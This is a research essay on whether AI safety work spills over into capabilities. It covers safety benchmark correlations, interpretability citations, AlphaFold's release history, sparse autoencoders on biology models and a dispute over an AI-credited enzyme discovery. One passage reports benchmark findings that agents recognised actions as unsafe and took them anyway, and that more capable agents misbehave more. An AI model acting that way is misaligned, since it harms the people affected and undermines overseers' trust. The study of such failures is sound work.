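*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) partly supports the main finding of *Safetywashing*. The study collected the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of the benchmarks. Safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other benchmarks in their own category. The findings were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

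A safety test can end up measuring reasoning. In one question from BBQ, a popular bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning benchmarks than to scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model.

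Desai and colleagues also found that format was a better predictor than subject of which benchmarks would agree, and that benchmarks graded by a language model were especially similar to one another. Part of any correlation between safety and capabilities may therefore come from the style of the questions or the grading, a problem that *Safetywashing* did not address.

The choice of models matters at least as much. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested AI agents, which act using software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The share of harmless records that models judged correctly had an 85% correlation with MMLU scores among the first nine models, but only 16% among 20. Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar capabilities differed in safety depending on who made them, so adding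 or removing one company's models can change a correlation.

The same doubt applies to the figures in *Safetywashing*. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 33% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from just below zero to about 64%. The models were also not independent, since eight of them were different sizes of Qwen1.5. This problem probably doesn't affect the very high and very low correlations, but it does affect many of those in the middle.

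Even a test that distinguishes models well may not distinguish safety from incompetence. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. By this measure, the safest of 18 models was Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the weakest on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found several preliminary reports that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more. In several of the benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. This fits Ren and colleagues' distinction between moral knowledge, which improved with capabilities, and behaviour, which often did not.

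### Counting citations

None of these studies follows a safety idea into later research, which citations can partly do. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) built a network of 185,384 papers from two leading conferences on language technology, together with the papers they cite and the papers that cite them. Most citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from outside that field. Papers on efficient methods, machine learning and large language models cited them especially often.

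A citation may only mean that the citing authors had read something relevant, so the researchers also read 556 papers and surveyed 138 people who work on language technology. They found many new methods that drew heavily on interpretability. The most influential papers from outside the field also cited interpretability research, but its findings had not driven their work.

Most respondents thought that without interpretability, the previous five years of progress would have been slower but not impossible. Those who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than others did. Of the five areas in the survey, respondents thought interpretability mattered least for engineering large language models, and 31% called it unimportant there.

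These results fit the view that interpretability has helped capabilities a little, mostly by suggesting ideas. But Mosbach and colleagues counted any research aimed at understanding language models more deeply, whether or not it related to safety. They recruited survey respondents partly through their own contacts, which may have attracted people who like the field. Their citation network also cannot include unpublished work inside the labs, where a spillover would matter most.

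Data on patents and staff moves have similar gaps. A published method may never appear in a patent, and staff moves are hard to trace from author lists.

### What a better measurement would need

A better measurement would start by comparing the same model with and without a safety method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. The tests should include cost and reliability as well as benchmark scores, because a capabilities score would not show faster text generation, as with H3, or cheaper scoring during training, as with Goodfire's probes. Someone other than the method's inventors should run the tests.

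A study of the overlap would have to track how other people use a safety method and estimate what they would have done without it. Bloom and colleagues used changes in tax incentives to separate cause from coincidence. AI labs could do so by choosing at random when to publish. Suppose a lab has 20 interpretability findings ready for release and equally suitable for sharing. It could publish ten, chosen at random, immediately and the other ten six months later, then compare how soon other labs used each group for safety and for capabilities.

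An experiment with twenty findings could detect only large differences, so several labs would probably have to take part. They would also need to let an auditor see how their teams used the findings. Because of the delay, other labs would get half of the safety benefits six months late, and the experiment should exclude any finding that fixes an urgent problem.

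## What happened when protein structure prediction was shared, and then restricted?

AlphaFold is the closest thing to a randomized experiment on how rival labs use shared findings, because Google DeepMind released two versions of the program on very different terms. In 2021 it made the code of AlphaFold 2 freely available. In May 2024 it described AlphaFold 3 in detail but withheld the code, and other groups had working equivalents within months. The two releases are hard to compare directly, because by 2024 far more people knew how to build such a program, and many of them had learned from the first release.

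### How the two versions work

Related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape while their sequences slowly change. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can spoil the fit unless the other changes too, so the two positions tend to change together. AlphaFold 2 lines up a protein's sequence with many related ones and uses these paired changes to estimate which parts of the chain lie close together. A second part of the network turns the estimates into a structure, treating each amino acid as a rigid frame with a side chain that can rotate.

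That last step depends on the geometry of amino acids, so it doesn't suit DNA or most drugs. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced it with a diffusion model, the kind of program that also generates images. During training, the researchers shift every atom of a known structure at random, and the network learns to recover the true positions:

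noisy position = true position + σ × random noise

The network has to correct fine details, such as the angle between two bonds, when the noise level σ is small, and work out the overall arrangement of the atoms when σ is large. To make a prediction, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Because it works with individual atoms, it can predict how proteins combine with DNA, RNA, metal ions and the small molecules that make up most drugs.

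AlphaFold 3 does much less processing of related sequences than AlphaFold 2, though its accuracy still drops when few of them are known. Diffusion also introduced a new error, in which the program sometimes produces a plausible structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. The researchers reduced this error by adding predictions to the training data from AlphaFold-Multimer, an extension of AlphaFold 2 that usually draws such stretches as long, loose loops.

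### What the 2021 release made possible

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021 and, with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), opened a free database of predicted structures. The database began with about 300,000 structures and grew to more than 214 million, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. Standard reference collections for biologists, such as UniProt, now include its predictions. A biologist who knows nothing about machine learning can look up a protein's predicted shape, so this part of the release required very little absorptive capacity. The institute and its partners have kept working on the database, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, November 2025) describes a new interface and updated coverage.

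The code helped people with more expertise. Almost immediately after the release, outside researchers found that simple changes to the input made AlphaFold 2 surprisingly good at predicting how proteins fit together. DeepMind trained AlphaFold-Multimer for that task, and Multimer's predictions later went into AlphaFold 3's training data. DeepMind may have planned Multimer anyway, but the outside researchers gave it early evidence that the idea worked.

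In GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst*, Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center listed other uses of the open code. Researchers had built websites that made the program easier to use, run it on very large numbers of proteins, and adapted it to particular types of protein, none of which DeepMind had offered. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) adds that structural biologists use the predictions to speed up their experiments. A group led from Columbia and Harvard rebuilt the program as OpenFold, which others can retrain. They found that a model trained only on proteins made of spirals (alpha helices) could still predict the rough geometry of flat sheets (beta sheets), which suggests that it had learned something more general than a catalogue of known shapes.

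This is good evidence of wide use, but weaker evidence of how much science the release added. Kovalevskiy and colleagues all work at DeepMind, and nobody can say what biologists would have done without the program. They would have had RoseTTAFold, a less accurate program that a University of Washington group published in the same month, drawing on what DeepMind had said at a conference the previous December. So the 2021 release probably added extra accuracy and the huge free database, rather than the first usable tool of its kind.

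### The protest over AlphaFold 3

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 with pseudocode, an outline of the steps that a programmer must still turn into working code. Outsiders could use AlphaFold 3 only through a website, which allowed only non-commercial work and, at first, ten predictions a day. The website accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so chemists could not try it on new drug candidates, even though one of the paper's main claims was that AlphaFold 3 could predict how proteins bind small molecules.

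Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). He and several colleagues sent the journal a protest letter on 14 May, and more than 1,000 scientists had signed it by the end of the month. They objected that nobody could properly check the paper's claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a program would take months, "wasting valuable time and resources". Two of the paper's senior authors soon said they were working on a release for academic use within six months.

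*Nature*'s editors defended publication on the grounds that private companies fund most of the world's research and that much of it never appears in a journal. They wanted companies to submit their work for review. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who co-led the OpenFold work at Columbia, objected to a double standard, since the journal expects academics to provide their code. The paper was harder to verify than an academic one would have been, but other developers still learned a great deal from it that DeepMind could have kept secret.

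### Commercial interest and biosecurity

DeepMind had said that the website balanced access for researchers with protecting commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun out of DeepMind in 2021 and also owned by Alphabet, had helped develop AlphaFold 3 and was already using it in its own projects and with pharmaceutical partners. A free commercial licence would have given its competitors the same tool.

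Biosecurity is a less convincing explanation. People worry that someone could use better predictions of biological molecules to design a toxin or a more dangerous virus. Magdalena Skipper, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, said that biosecurity is one factor the journal considers when deciding whether authors must release code. But an opinion piece in Undark pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given this reason. John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, reportedly said that the developers had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the marginal biosecurity risks.

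A website has one safety advantage: its operator can see users' requests and refuse some of them. Nobody can do that once a program is running on someone else's computer. This would be a good reason to withhold a dangerous program's code, but it would be an equally good reason to withhold the pseudocode, which DeepMind published on the first day.

On 11 November 2024 DeepMind released code for running AlphaFold 3, and Abramson and colleagues' *Addendum* (2024) recorded the change in *Nature* two weeks later. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but only academic researchers could apply for the trained weights. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024), the terms also covered the predictions, so a drug company could not ask a university to run the program for it. DeepMind did not release the training code, and Drug Discovery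 Online (2025) reported that it was still unavailable a year later.

### How quickly others rebuilt it

By November, other groups had already built their own versions. The table measures each replication lag from the day the AlphaFold 3 paper appeared.

| Program | Maker | First release | Licence | Replication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu's PaddleHelix team | August 2024 | Academic research only | Just under 4 months |
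| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery, a US start-up | September 2024 | Website free for all uses; code at first non-commercial, later Apache 2.0 | 4 months |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | MIT licence | 6 months |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 at the latest | Apache 2.0 in 2026 versions | 8 months at most |
| OpenFold3 (preview) | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Nearly 18 months |

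The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences both allow commercial use, so the licence mattered to a drug company at least as much as the release date. Chai Discovery let companies use its website for drug discovery, but Maginative's *Chai Discovery Releases Powerful New Open AI Model for Molecular Structure Prediction* reported that the downloadable version was for non-commercial use. The company later dropped that limit. Boltz-1 came out about a week after DeepMind's code and had far fewer restrictions. Scientists had criticised AlphaFold 3 partly for its ban on commercial use, according to MIT News' *Researchers introduce Boltz-1, open-source model predicting biomolecular structures*.

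The MIT group's account shows how much a detailed paper gives away. Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, began by reproducing AlphaFold 3 from its supplementary material, then looked for improvements. They trained for 68,000 steps with 128 examples in each, while AlphaFold 3 had taken nearly 150,000 steps with 256:

68,000 × 128 ≈ 8.7 million examples

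150,000 × 256 ≈ 38.4 million examples

They estimated that AlphaFold 3 needed about four times as much computing time, and they credited their own improvements with part of the saving. DeepMind's open release of AlphaFold 2 in 2021 had also made it easier to copy AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind restricted. About 270,000 of their training structures came from OpenFold's collection of predictions, and they searched for related sequences with a tool from ColabFold, a project that had made AlphaFold 2 easier to run. ByteDance's team also used predictions from AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold.

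ByteDance's developers had to correct typographical errors and resolve ambiguous passages in the AlphaFold 3 paper, according to EMBL-EBI's *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?* OpenFold's developers found that the paper left out some technical settings, and Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reported that small differences remained between OpenFold3 and AlphaFold 3. These problems slowed people down but did not stop any experienced group.

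### Why drug companies paid for a free program

OpenFold3 was the slowest of the five and the one that drug companies helped pay for. Members of the OpenFold Consortium contributed money, computing power and scientific expertise, according to SynBioBeta's *OpenFold Consortium Unveils Preview OpenFold3*. In Arrow's account, companies should be reluctant to fund something their competitors will get for free.

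One reason they did so is that drug companies sell medicines, and a structure predictor is only a tool for developing them. A drug company's advantage over competitors lies largely in its private data and drug candidates. The chemist and blogger Derek Lowe made a related point when AlphaFold 3 appeared, warning that a better structure does not lead straight to a drug or make the drug any less toxic. A company loses fairly little if a competitor has the same tool, and sharing the cost is cheaper than building a private version.

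The companies also wanted a program they could change. In a press release from the OpenFold Consortium, Peter Clark of Novo Nordisk praised a model that the wider community could use, adapt and improve. Another member, with crop-science and pharmaceutical divisions, planned to fine-tune OpenFold3 on its internal data. AlQuraishi had given the same reason for rebuilding AlphaFold 3. Companies cannot fine-tune AlphaFold 3 on DeepMind's website, and most would be unwilling to send confidential structures to a firm with its own drug business.

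Five drug companies collaborated on a federated project before OpenFold3's official release, Science News reported. In federated training, each company trains the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the weights, so all the companies get a better model while their data stay private. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium published its training data too, so outsiders can now repeat the whole process.

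### How accurate the equivalents were

In their developers' own tests, the first equivalents looked as good as the original. Chai-1 scored 77% on PoseBusters, a test with 428 complexes of a protein and a small molecule, and AlphaFold 3 scored 76%. One percentage point is about four complexes. The score is the share of small molecules that a program places to within 2 ångströms, slightly more than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. The error is a root mean square over the molecule's n atoms:

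RMSD = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n)

Here d₁ is the distance between the predicted and true positions of the first atom, after lining up the surrounding part of the protein.

AlphaFold 3 clearly led in independent tests. FoldBench, a 2025 benchmark by Xu and colleagues, left out targets that closely resembled the training data. EMBL-EBI reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 64.9% of small molecules correctly, nearly ten percentage points more than second-placed Boltz-1. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* tested predictions of how antibodies and T-cell receptors, two parts of the immune system, attach to their targets, and AlphaFold 3 generally did better than Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on all three kinds of complex. Boltz-2, which MIT's group released in 2025, can also predict how strongly a small molecule binds, but *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody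 binding prediction* describes its structures as still slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3's.

The copies of AlphaFold 3 sometimes fixed its faults. Wohlwend and colleagues, who developed Boltz-1, checked whether predictions obeyed basic chemistry, for example whether atoms overlapped. About 58% of AlphaFold 3's predictions passed every check. A version of Boltz-1 that steers the diffusion process away from impossible structures passed 97%, with similar accuracy otherwise. The developers ran this test themselves, but passing such checks is easier to verify than overall accuracy.

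High scores can also partly reflect memorized training data. One group altered a protein's binding site so that a molecule such as ATP, which cells use for energy, should no longer fit there. AlphaFold 3 still put the molecule in its usual place. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* treats this as evidence that the program partly remembers its training data. FoldBench supports this interpretation, since AlphaFold 3 became less accurate as small molecules became less similar to those it had trained on.

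For proteins on their own, DeepMind had withheld less than the protest might suggest, because AlphaFold 3's main advantage was with other molecules. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) used the results of a regular competition in which groups predict structures before they are public. AlphaFold 3 predicted protein complexes slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2, but the difference disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate very large numbers of candidates. People with enough computing power could therefore get similar results from AlphaFold 2, which had been free since 2021.

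### Open programs overtake AlphaFold 3

By 2026, developers of open programs were claiming to have passed AlphaFold 3. The Protenix project described its first full version as the first fully open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 while matching its training cut-off, model size and computing budget for each prediction. ByteDance followed with Protenix-v2, which HubLens' *Protenix* (2026) lists under the Apache 2.0 licence. On 27 May, Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation, announced ESMFold2, which is also free for commercial use. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) cites a third program, OpenDDE, as the work of Aureka Research.

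Earlier claims of this kind had often failed under independent testing, so Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* ran the three newest programs on identical inputs. The tests covered antibodies attached to their targets, which AlphaFold 3 had predicted better than its rivals, although it still got more than half of them wrong on FoldBench.

| Program | Acceptable predictions, FoldBench | Acceptable predictions, stricter test |
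|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenDDE v1 | 76.1% | 64.5% |
| OpenDDE, antibody version | – | 68.2% |

The stricter test used only structures from after September 2021, so that the programs could not have seen them in training. The gaps were much smaller on this test, and Protenix-v2 fell behind AlphaFold 3. All five percentages would fit a test of 110 cases. If that was its size, ESMFold2 beat AlphaFold 3 by five cases and Protenix-v2 lost to it by three, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

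The large gaps on FoldBench are unlikely to be luck, but the comparison may not be entirely fair. Tamarind Bio took AlphaFold 3's FoldBench score from earlier work instead of rerunning the program. Antibody predictions improve greatly when a program generates many candidates and picks the best, and Abramson and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's predictions were still improving at 1,000 runs. Tamarind Bio also sells access to the newer programs. At most, these results support the claim that open programs have caught up with AlphaFold 3 on antibodies and probably passed it.

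By then AlphaFold 3 was no longer Alphabet's best system. On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced its Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE, in a 27-page report. Scientific American reported that developers of open tools were left guessing how it worked. According to Endpoints News, the company claimed that IsoDDE more than doubled AlphaFold 3's success rate at predicting the structures of proteins bound to drugs and of antibodies bound to their targets. The company also reported accurate predictions for proteins and molecules unlike those in the training data, where AlphaFold 3 had been weaker. Nobody outside the company can check these claims or find out whether OpenDDE matches IsoDDE. In May, Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion to develop its engine further.

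### What keeping the code achieved

DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code, but competitors took only about four months to build a rough equivalent and six to offer one that any company could download and use. Matching AlphaFold 3 on the hardest problems took much longer, about two years for antibodies. DeepMind kept its lead on these problems for a time after it released the code in November 2024, which suggests that much of the lead came from its training process and experience. The release let academics run the program, but it didn't show them exactly how DeepMind had trained it.

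The restriction hindered science. At least five groups spent time and computing power rebuilding a program that already existed, and for six months outsiders could not examine its weights to see what it had learned. Some of the rebuilding was useful because it uncovered mistakes in the program's description and produced versions that others can retrain. Several groups would probably have rebuilt the program even if DeepMind had released the code in May, because they wanted to train it on new data or use it commercially.

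DeepMind had some precedent in AlphaZero, its chess program. It never released the program, so volunteers rebuilt it from the published description as Leela Chess Zero. In the comments under Retraction Watch's article, one reader cited Leela as proof that the description was inadequate, because Leela played worse than AlphaZero. Another replied that Leela had overtaken AlphaZero years earlier. Both could be right if Leela was weaker at first and overtook AlphaZero later. AlphaFold 3's equivalents followed a similar course.

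A developer who wants to stop others from using a method therefore has to decide to withhold it before describing it. Isomorphic Labs seems to have drawn that conclusion with IsoDDE, though its motive was presumably commercial. Competitors can still learn from a report with no method that a certain accuracy is possible, which may persuade them to keep trying. It is too early to know how much longer replication will take this time. If it is quick, competitors probably did not need much of the information in the AlphaFold 3 paper.

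### Where the comparison with safety research fails

Abramson and colleagues trained AlphaFold 3 entirely on public data, so a competitor could start with the same data on the day the paper appeared. The most important source was the Protein Data Bank, where scientists have deposited structures for decades. Safety researchers at AI labs, by contrast, often work with things that outsiders don't have, such as the activations of a closed model or human ratings of its answers. A rival can copy the method from a paper but has to apply it to a different model and different data, and may get a different result.

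Computing was cheap too. Figures in the Chai-1 and Protenix reports imply that the final training run for such a program costs around $100,000, not counting earlier experiments. A university group or a small start-up can afford that. Some interpretability work is also cheap, but a collection on the scale of Gemma Scope is not, and testing a new way of training frontier models requires a frontier model. Fewer organisations could copy this more expensive research, but the largest rival labs still could, so high costs keep safety methods from universities more than from competitors.

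The biggest difference from interpretability is that protein researchers can tell whether a copy works, and by the end of 2024 they had several benchmarks for doing so. Even then, developers' claims to have matched AlphaFold 3 proved overstated. In interpretability, good reconstruction proved a poor guide to the quality of a sparse autoencoder. A lab could reproduce a rival's safety method exactly and still not know whether its own model had become safer.

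## Who benefits when interpretability is applied to biology models?

Interpretability researchers seldom have known answers to check their findings against, but biologists have spent decades compiling something close to that. Public databases record which stretches of a protein bind metal, cross a membrane or fold into a particular shape. If a feature in a protein model seems to stand for a binding site, anyone can look up whether the proteins that activate it have one there. This made biology an attractive second use for sparse autoencoders, and academics and a start-up began using them this way early. By 2026 Anthropic, which had done much to develop the method, had its own biology laboratory and was in a dispute with one of its users over a discovery.

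### Finding features in a protein model

A protein language model processes amino acids much as a chatbot processes words. Meta trained ESM-2 to predict hidden amino acids in natural protein sequences. The training data did not label which parts of a protein bind metal, but that information would help predict the hidden amino acids, so the model's activations may contain it.

*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small, six-layer version of ESM-2. Each layer produces 320 activations per amino acid, and each autoencoder has 10,240 features.

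One feature in the fourth layer of ESM-2, number 1503, is active almost only on the barrel of TonB-dependent receptors. These proteins sit in the outer membrane of some bacteria and let in iron and other nutrients through the barrel, a tube made from a curled sheet. ESM-2 was trained only on sequences, so the feature must depend on sequence patterns that go with this kind of barrel. Two similar features are also active on other kinds of barrel-shaped proteins.

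Simon and Zou measured how well a feature matches a label with an F1 score, which is high only if both of its parts are high:

precision = share of the amino acids activating the feature that have the label

recall = share of the labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Feature 1503 scored 0.998, and the two broader ones scored 0.793 and 0.611.

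Counting recall by region can give a high score to a feature that is active on only a small part of each region. Another feature is active on just two positions in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall and F1 score are both 1.0 when counted by region, but 0.011 and about 0.02 when counted by amino acid. Counting by region is defensible, since two positions may be enough to recognise the region, but a high score doesn't mean that a feature marks where a region begins and ends.

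### What the counts show

Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a protein database that curators review. They counted a match when the F1 score was above 0.5 in two separate sets of proteins. They also repeated the whole procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights.

| | Single neurons | Autoencoder features | Features from the shuffled model |
|---|---|---|---|
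| Number per layer | 320 | 10,240 | 10,240 |
| Most matches in any layer | 46 | 2,548 | 0 |
| Share of that layer | 14% | 25% | 0% |
| Distinct concepts matched | 15 | 143 | 0 |

The autoencoder's 2,548 matches are 55 times the 46 they are compared with, but it had 32 times as many chances to find a match, so its advantage as a share of the layer is less than two to one. The rise from 15 concepts to 143 is more impressive, though the extra chances help there too. The best evidence that the matches are real comes from the shuffled model. The autoencoder had just as many features there, and hundreds of them were active on a particular amino acid, but none matched a biological concept.

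A match alone doesn't show that ESM-2 uses a feature to make predictions, so Simon and Zou also tried changing a few features. In collagen, the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. They hid the amino acid three places after one glycine, then strengthened features for this pattern at that glycine. ESM-2 gave a higher probability to glycine at the hidden position. They deliberately chose a simple case and expected more complex biology to be harder to control.

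### From proteins to DNA

Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, is a much larger model, trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA. Its design descends from Hyena, so research on induction heads had probably influenced it slightly before anyone studied its internals. Goodfire used techniques it had developed for language models to train autoencoders on one of Evo 2's layers, then worked with Arc's scientists to compare the features with known biology. Brixi et al. (2026), in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report features that correspond to the boundaries between exons and introns, among other things. Exons are the stretches of a gene that a cell keeps when it edits its working copy, and introns are the stretches it cuts out.

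Later work mostly supports the method's usefulness for DNA. *Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* found Evo 2's autoencoder features more interpretable than its raw activations in 42 of 55 tests.

### Known biology and new biology

Recovering a textbook fact is a good test of the tool, but biologists learn nothing new about proteins from it. Some of InterPLM's results go slightly further. One feature is active on an amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found the motif listed for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro, so the feature had pointed them to a label missing from Swiss-Prot but already known to other biologists.

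Simon and Zou also used a feature to suggest where certain bacterial enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar compound. Those binding sites had no labels, so this is a real hypothesis, though it still needs an experiment. The features could yield many more hypotheses, since fewer than 20% of them matched any Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label 1,200 features, using a method similar to one earlier researchers had used with GPT-4, and the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. The features are therefore fairly consistent, but they may still be of no interest to biologists.

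Goodfire's projects from 2026 are closer to medicine. In April, Goodfire described a probe that uses Evo 2's activations to predict whether a change in someone's DNA is likely to cause disease. Because reliable labels for such changes are scarce, the researchers left Evo 2 unchanged and trained only a small classifier. Averaging the activations, the usual way to summarise a long sequence, blurs together information from different positions. Goodfire's probe instead records which features occur together. It is more like the simple probes that had beaten autoencoders in Google DeepMind's tests than like InterPLM. It could be very useful to a clinic even if it explained nothing new about the disease.

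Goodfire's most direct claim to a discovery is its January project, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease, so a claim to have found one is easier to test than a claim about what a feature means. The test should use patients from a separate study, because a model can appear to have learned about the disease when it has only learned how one clinic handled its samples.

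### Who gained

As far as outsiders can see, academic users have benefited most. Simon and Zou released their code and a website for browsing the features they found. Anyone can download *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*, the autoencoder from the Evo 2 paper. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer* shows features across 100 bacterial genomes, and biologists can use it without knowing how to train an autoencoder.

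Goodfire gave that autoencoder away, but as a company seeking partners in biology, it can sell the experience it gained from making it. There is much less evidence that drug companies benefit. Better predictions about harmful mutations would help them choose what to work on, but a company that had found a drug target this way would have good reason not to disclose it.

Anthropic, which had done most to develop the method, seems to have earned almost nothing directly from these projects beyond a small sale when Simon and Zou used Claude to describe features. It may have gained more from ideas developed in the biology work. The Evo 2 paper includes a way to label features that starts from a concept and searches for features that distinguish it, instead of starting from a feature and guessing what it means. Mukherjee, who explains the technique in a blog post, had not seen it elsewhere in research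 on autoencoders and thinks it would interest people who study language models. If they adopt it, work in biology will have improved a method developed for safety research.

### The disputed CRISPR-like system

Anthropic then began doing biology itself. On 23 September 2026, its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) introduced a new life sciences group and the group's first result, which Anthropic said Claude had found "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how the agents first collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They then picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

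Anthropic named one of these systems ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles the part of CRISPR where a row of repeats stores the guides that direct an enzyme to its target. Other biologists had already identified the reverse transcriptase, so Anthropic claims only the repeats and the partner gene as new.

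*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) reports that the repeats appear as separate pieces of RNA when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. This suggests that the repeats do something, but nobody knows what, and the team has not shown that the enzyme is active. Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT had got further with TIGR-Tas, another family with CRISPR-like repeats, which it found earlier using a protein language model. The McGovern Institute says those repeats encode RNA guides. Zhang called ART "genuinely intriguing". According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, another biologist objected in a viral post that spotting an odd pattern is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed the post.

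Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected more specifically that Anthropic's finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) adds that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022, and that his team called them "jumbotrons" because they occur in very large viruses. The team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had published nothing. It regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on what the team shared.

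In October he told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding." According to Recul's account of the interview, he did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and acknowledged that he could not show it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team could not see such transcripts. The first point doesn't answer Mestre, whose work was unpublished. But if the other two are correct, his team's conversations reached neither the model nor the people who directed it.

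Anthropic's own documents partly support Mestre on human direction. Bot Mutiny quotes the technical report as describing a first phase "without human intervention" and a second in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The biologist Ilya Finkelstein pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Choosing to search reverse transcriptases was an informed decision, since related enzymes had already proved useful.

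Interpretability provides some evidence for Anthropic's account. One of the six authors, Emmanuel Ameisen, had worked on the company's circuit-tracing research. The team traced Claude's recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. The agents had the sequence in front of them, so Claude could have noticed the repeats without having seen Mestre's drafts. But the tracing doesn't explain why the agents judged this family worth a report, and earlier knowledge could have influenced that choice. The team also used interpretability to explain the discovery of ART after Claude had made it, so it didn't contribute to the discovery.

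### Can knowledge pass from users to the toolmaker?

Claude could have reached the same result in several ways. Mestre fears that it was trained on private conversations. It may also have learned from his published work, since *UG/Abi*, which he wrote with Gao, Zhang and others, had described a diverse family of bacterial reverse transcriptases. Or it may have made the discovery independently from the same public databases. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", which makes independent discovery more likely and weakens Anthropic's claim to have been first.

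An outside auditor could probably narrow this down by searching Claude's training data for Mestre's drafts, or for the nickname "jumbotrons" near any mention of viruses. Another company's model that had never received his drafts could repeat Claude's search. If it also reported ART, a leak would not be needed to explain the result, though one could still have occurred. Mestre could also show the auditor dated drafts. Without such checks, outsiders have only Anthropic's word that the conversations stayed out of training, and Mestre's word about what they contained.

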